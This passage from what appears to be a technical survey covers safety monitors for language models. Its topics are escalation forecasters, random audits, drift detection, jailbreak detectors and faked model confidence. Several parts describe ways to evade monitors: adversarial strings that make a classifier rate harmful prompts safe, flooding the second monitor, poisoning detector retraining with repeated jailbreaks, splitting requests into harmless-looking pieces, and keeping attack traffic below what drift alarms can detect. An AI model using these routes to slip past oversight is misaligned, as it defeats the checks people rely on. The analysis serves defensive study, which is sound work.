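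A check can also disappear because of a software fault. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as monitors under tight output limits. With a limit of 16 tokens, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid scores in 100 attempts each. Their hidden reasoning had used up the limit, and the software read the empty reply as a default score. To give valid scores about half the time, o3 needed a limit of 46 tokens on harmless prompts and 117 on harmful prompts with attack strings attached. An operator should treat a missing verdict as a failed check and never as a safe verdict.

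### What a second alarm adds

How much the second monitor helps depends on how many attacks both monitors miss. Leong tested 49 harmful prompts whose added strings of characters made a small classifier, DeBERTa, rate them as safe. Llama Guard 3 still flagged 37 of them, and another small classifier flagged 46. An attack that targeted two closely related classifiers, with full access to both, did better and brought both scores below one half on 11 of 20 prompts.

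An attacker who cannot increase the misses can still raise costs and false alarms. Suppose 5% of harmless messages get an unfavourable forecast and go to monitor 2, which wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages it checks. This adds false alarms on at most 0.05% of harmless messages. If the attacker can make every forecast unfavourable, all messages go to monitor 2 and the added false alarms rise to up to 1%. Attackers mostly control only their own messages, but they can plant text on a web page that other people's AI agents will read, causing false alarms that disrupt those people's work.

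An attacker can disable the second check by flooding monitor 2 with doubtful messages, if the system lets messages through whenever monitor 2 is too busy. Making the excess messages wait prevents this but delays honest users.

### Random audits

An operator can also send a random share of the skipped inputs to the strong monitor, whatever the forecast, because the attacker cannot influence the random draw, even if they can steer the forecast.

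Suppose the operator audits 2% of skipped inputs with a monitor that catches 90% of harmful ones. The chance of catching a single harmful message is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. For n independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.018)^n.

| Harmful attempts | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 50 | 60% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 250 | 99% |

On average, about 55 harmful messages get through before an audit catches one. Audits therefore work against attackers who need many successes, such as someone selling access to a jailbreak, but do little against an attacker who needs one answer. To catch a single attempt half the time, the operator would have to audit 56% of the skipped inputs, which would use up much of the saving from skipping them.

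The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. The random draws can be, but the strong monitor's mistakes often aren't, because an attacker tends to send variations on one jailbreak. Suppose the strong monitor catches every variation of nine jailbreaks out of ten and none of the tenth. The chance of a catch in 100 attempts is then

0.9 × (1 − 0.98^100) = 78%,

and no number of attempts can raise it above 90%. If the attacker has already found a jailbreak that reliably fools the strong monitor, the audit won't catch it at all.

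Auditing 2% of messages takes about as much work as auditing 2% of accounts, but is far more likely to catch an attacker who makes many attempts. If the operator picks 2% of accounts and checks everything they send, an attacker with one account has only about a 2% chance of getting caught, even after 100 attempts. But an attacker can also split a harmful request into pieces that look harmless on their own, so the strong monitor should see each selected message along with the surrounding conversation.

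Audits produce many false alarms when harm is rare. Suppose a million skipped messages include 100 harmful ones, and the operator audits 20,000 of them and catches 1.8 harmful ones on average. If the strong monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, it raises about 200 false alarms, or roughly 110 for each real catch. One confirmed catch can still justify a lot of reviewing, because the operator can search past traffic for similar messages.

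### Noticing decay without labels

Forecasters get worse as users, attackers and the monitor change. Audits eventually reveal this, but confirmed errors accumulate slowly, so researchers have looked in unlabelled traffic for signs that a forecaster is getting worse.

The simplest approach estimates a classifier's accuracy from its confidence. Garg and colleagues proved that every such estimate depends on assumptions about how the inputs have changed. They also developed a practical method called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a monitor is right on 90% of a labelled set, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of those verdicts exceed. If 84% of verdicts on new traffic exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 84%. In their tests, mostly on images, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But an attack that makes a monitor confident in wrong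 verdicts would raise the estimate.

*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses a forecaster to assess a classifier on a whole set of inputs. It estimates the chance that each verdict is right, using 12 signals from the classifier's output. A statistical test compares the average estimate on new inputs with the average on a labelled test set. The filter labels the classifier suitable only if the evidence shows that accuracy has not fallen by more than a chosen margin. Otherwise, the result is "inconclusive".

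Pouget and colleagues tested the filter in nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images. In the roughly 8,400 experiments where accuracy had fallen by more than 3 percentage points, the filter never declared the classifier suitable. It wrongly declared the classifier suitable a few times when the fall was smaller. They assume that users provide representative data and do not try to deceive the filter. They also warn that the filter assesses average accuracy, which is not enough where a single error could be dangerous.

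Jailbreaks change over time. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) combined real chatbot requests from 2023 with jailbreaks people shared online that year. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Retraining the detector every week on its own verdicts prevented most of this decay. With false alarms held at 0.1%, the average miss rate fell from 4.2% to 0.3%, the same as with human labels. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the detector could label most new ones correctly. Two kinds of attack were absent from the data, and the detector caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

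Piet and colleagues built a separate check for new kinds of attack, and it needs no labels. When a chatbot gives a harmful reply, the check replaces the harmful request in the user's prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the chatbot answers several of them, the rest of the prompt is probably a jailbreak. The check caught 51% of one unfamiliar kind of attack and 79% of the other. It missed more of the familiar jailbreaks than the retrained detector did, but an operator can use its catches to see what the detector is missing.

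Piet and colleagues assume that attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who did know could take a jailbreak that the detector classifies as safe and send many copies of it. Weekly retraining would then raise the detector's confidence that the jailbreak is harmless.

*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested several alarms side by side on a classifier of toxic comments. On later comments from the same collection, the toxic comments that the classifier missed rose by 1.2 percentage points as a share of all comments. None of the alarms for changes in wording, in the classifier's uncertainty or in predicted toxicity went off. The alarms that did go off used human annotations of attacks on people's identity, or the true labels, which an operator would not have for live traffic.

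On a different dataset, where the same share rose by 13.1 points, the alarms for uncertainty and predicted toxicity did go off. Unlabelled signals may therefore reveal a large failure but not a small one.

### When hostile messages are rare

Alarms based on traffic as a whole have trouble detecting a small number of attacks. If attackers send a fraction *a* of the messages, they can change the average of any score between 0 and 1 by at most *a*. The same limit applies to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the fractions of two samples that score below the threshold.

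Chance alone can produce large differences between small samples. The statistic is above 0.19 in about 5% of comparisons between two samples of 100 ordinary scores. Leong's alarm used the latest 100 scores, so about 20% of the traffic had to be unusual before it detected the change in 80% of simulated runs. Detecting unusual traffic that makes up only 0.1% of the total this way would require about 3.7 million scores in each sample, and ordinary traffic would probably change by more than 0.1% while those scores were being collected.

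Alarms that add up small deviations over time do better. In Leong's simulation, one detected unusual messages when they made up 4% of the total, but only after about 930 messages, some 37 of them unusual. A careful attacker would send a far smaller share. Harmless changes also set these alarms off easily. When harmless messages came from five sources instead of one, the false-alarm rate of the 100-score alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

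The most dangerous messages may be undetectable from the scores, because a message that fools the monitor gets the same score as a harmless one. Leong fed DeBERTa 22 attacks designed to fool it, and the alarm on its scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard rated most of the same attacks as dangerous, and an alarm on its scores went off in 14 of 40 runs. Watching a monitor that the attacker did not target helps somewhat, but an operator could learn more from its verdicts on individual messages than from changes in its average score. The drift alarm that Sandoval and Topcu built from their probes has the same basic weakness, since it also goes off only when the overall rate of doubtful verdicts changes.

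### Who forecasts the forecaster?

If a monitor needs a forecaster because it makes mistakes, the forecaster would seem to need one too, and so on without end. Adding more forecasters does not solve this, because combining their outputs creates a larger forecaster that can also be wrong.

Human labels on a random sample can end the regress. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen verdicts that the system trusted and find ten errors. The error rate among trusted verdicts is then between about 0.5% and 1.8%, with 95% confidence. This estimate doesn't depend on how the system chose which verdicts to trust, so the operator doesn't have to assume that the forecaster works.

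Pouget and colleagues recommend a similar check for their filter. Suppose the forecaster estimates 90% accuracy on a new user's data, but a small labelled sample shows 84%, so the forecaster overestimates accuracy by 6 points. If its estimate for the test set is correct and the operator will accept a 3-point fall in accuracy, the filter should now require the new estimate to be at least 3 points higher than the test-set estimate.

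How much the forecaster matters also depends on how it is used. If it can only add checks, the operator still has monitor 1 when the forecaster fails, and can measure monitor 1's miss rate without a forecaster.

The objection still partly holds. A random sample measures an average over past traffic, and it can't show whether the next trusted verdict is one of the errors. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they mislabel 2% of messages, a measured error rate of 1% is weak evidence of the true rate. Where privacy rules forbid reading the traffic, the operator can't label a random sample.

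### Faked uncertainty

The operator can also be dishonest. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly rejecting them. It makes its model report low confidence on their applications, then sends them through a long review that many will abandon. A company could do the same with a safety monitor, for instance by making it report low confidence on messages that criticize the company and using that as a reason to hold them back.

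The researchers' method, Mirage, trains a model normally on most inputs. On a chosen group, it trains the model to give the correct answer a probability of

ε + (1 − ε) / C

and every other answer (1 − ε) / C, where C is the number of possible answers. With two answers and ε = 0.2, the correct answer gets 60% and the wrong one 40%. The model still chooses correctly, but its confidence is low enough to trigger a review.

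In one test, the group was people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a loan for home improvements. The model's overall accuracy was 91.7% before the change and 91.8% after it, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the change. The change did show up in the calibration error, which rose from 0.009 to 0.029 and was 0.114 among predictions near the confidence level Mirage targeted.

An auditor could test calibration on labelled examples, but a dishonest operator might report false confidence scores or run a different model for the audit. Rabanser and colleagues propose using a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator first commits to a model, which fixes its parameters while keeping them secret. The operator then proves that this model produced the confidence scores on the auditor's examples and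 that the calibration error at every confidence level is below an agreed limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

The audit works only if the examples include enough people from the affected group, and the auditor may not know which group that is. The audit is also slow for large models. The proof took 0.42 seconds per example for the credit model but an estimated 333 seconds for a model that guesses people's ages from photographs. At that speed, 1,000 examples would take almost four days. Guard models with billions of parameters are far larger than the age-guessing model.

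A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty either, since many guard models trained honestly are badly calibrated. But those models are usually overconfident, whereas Mirage makes a model underconfident. An auditor could therefore make the test more specific by looking only for confidence levels at which the monitor is right much more often than its confidence implies.
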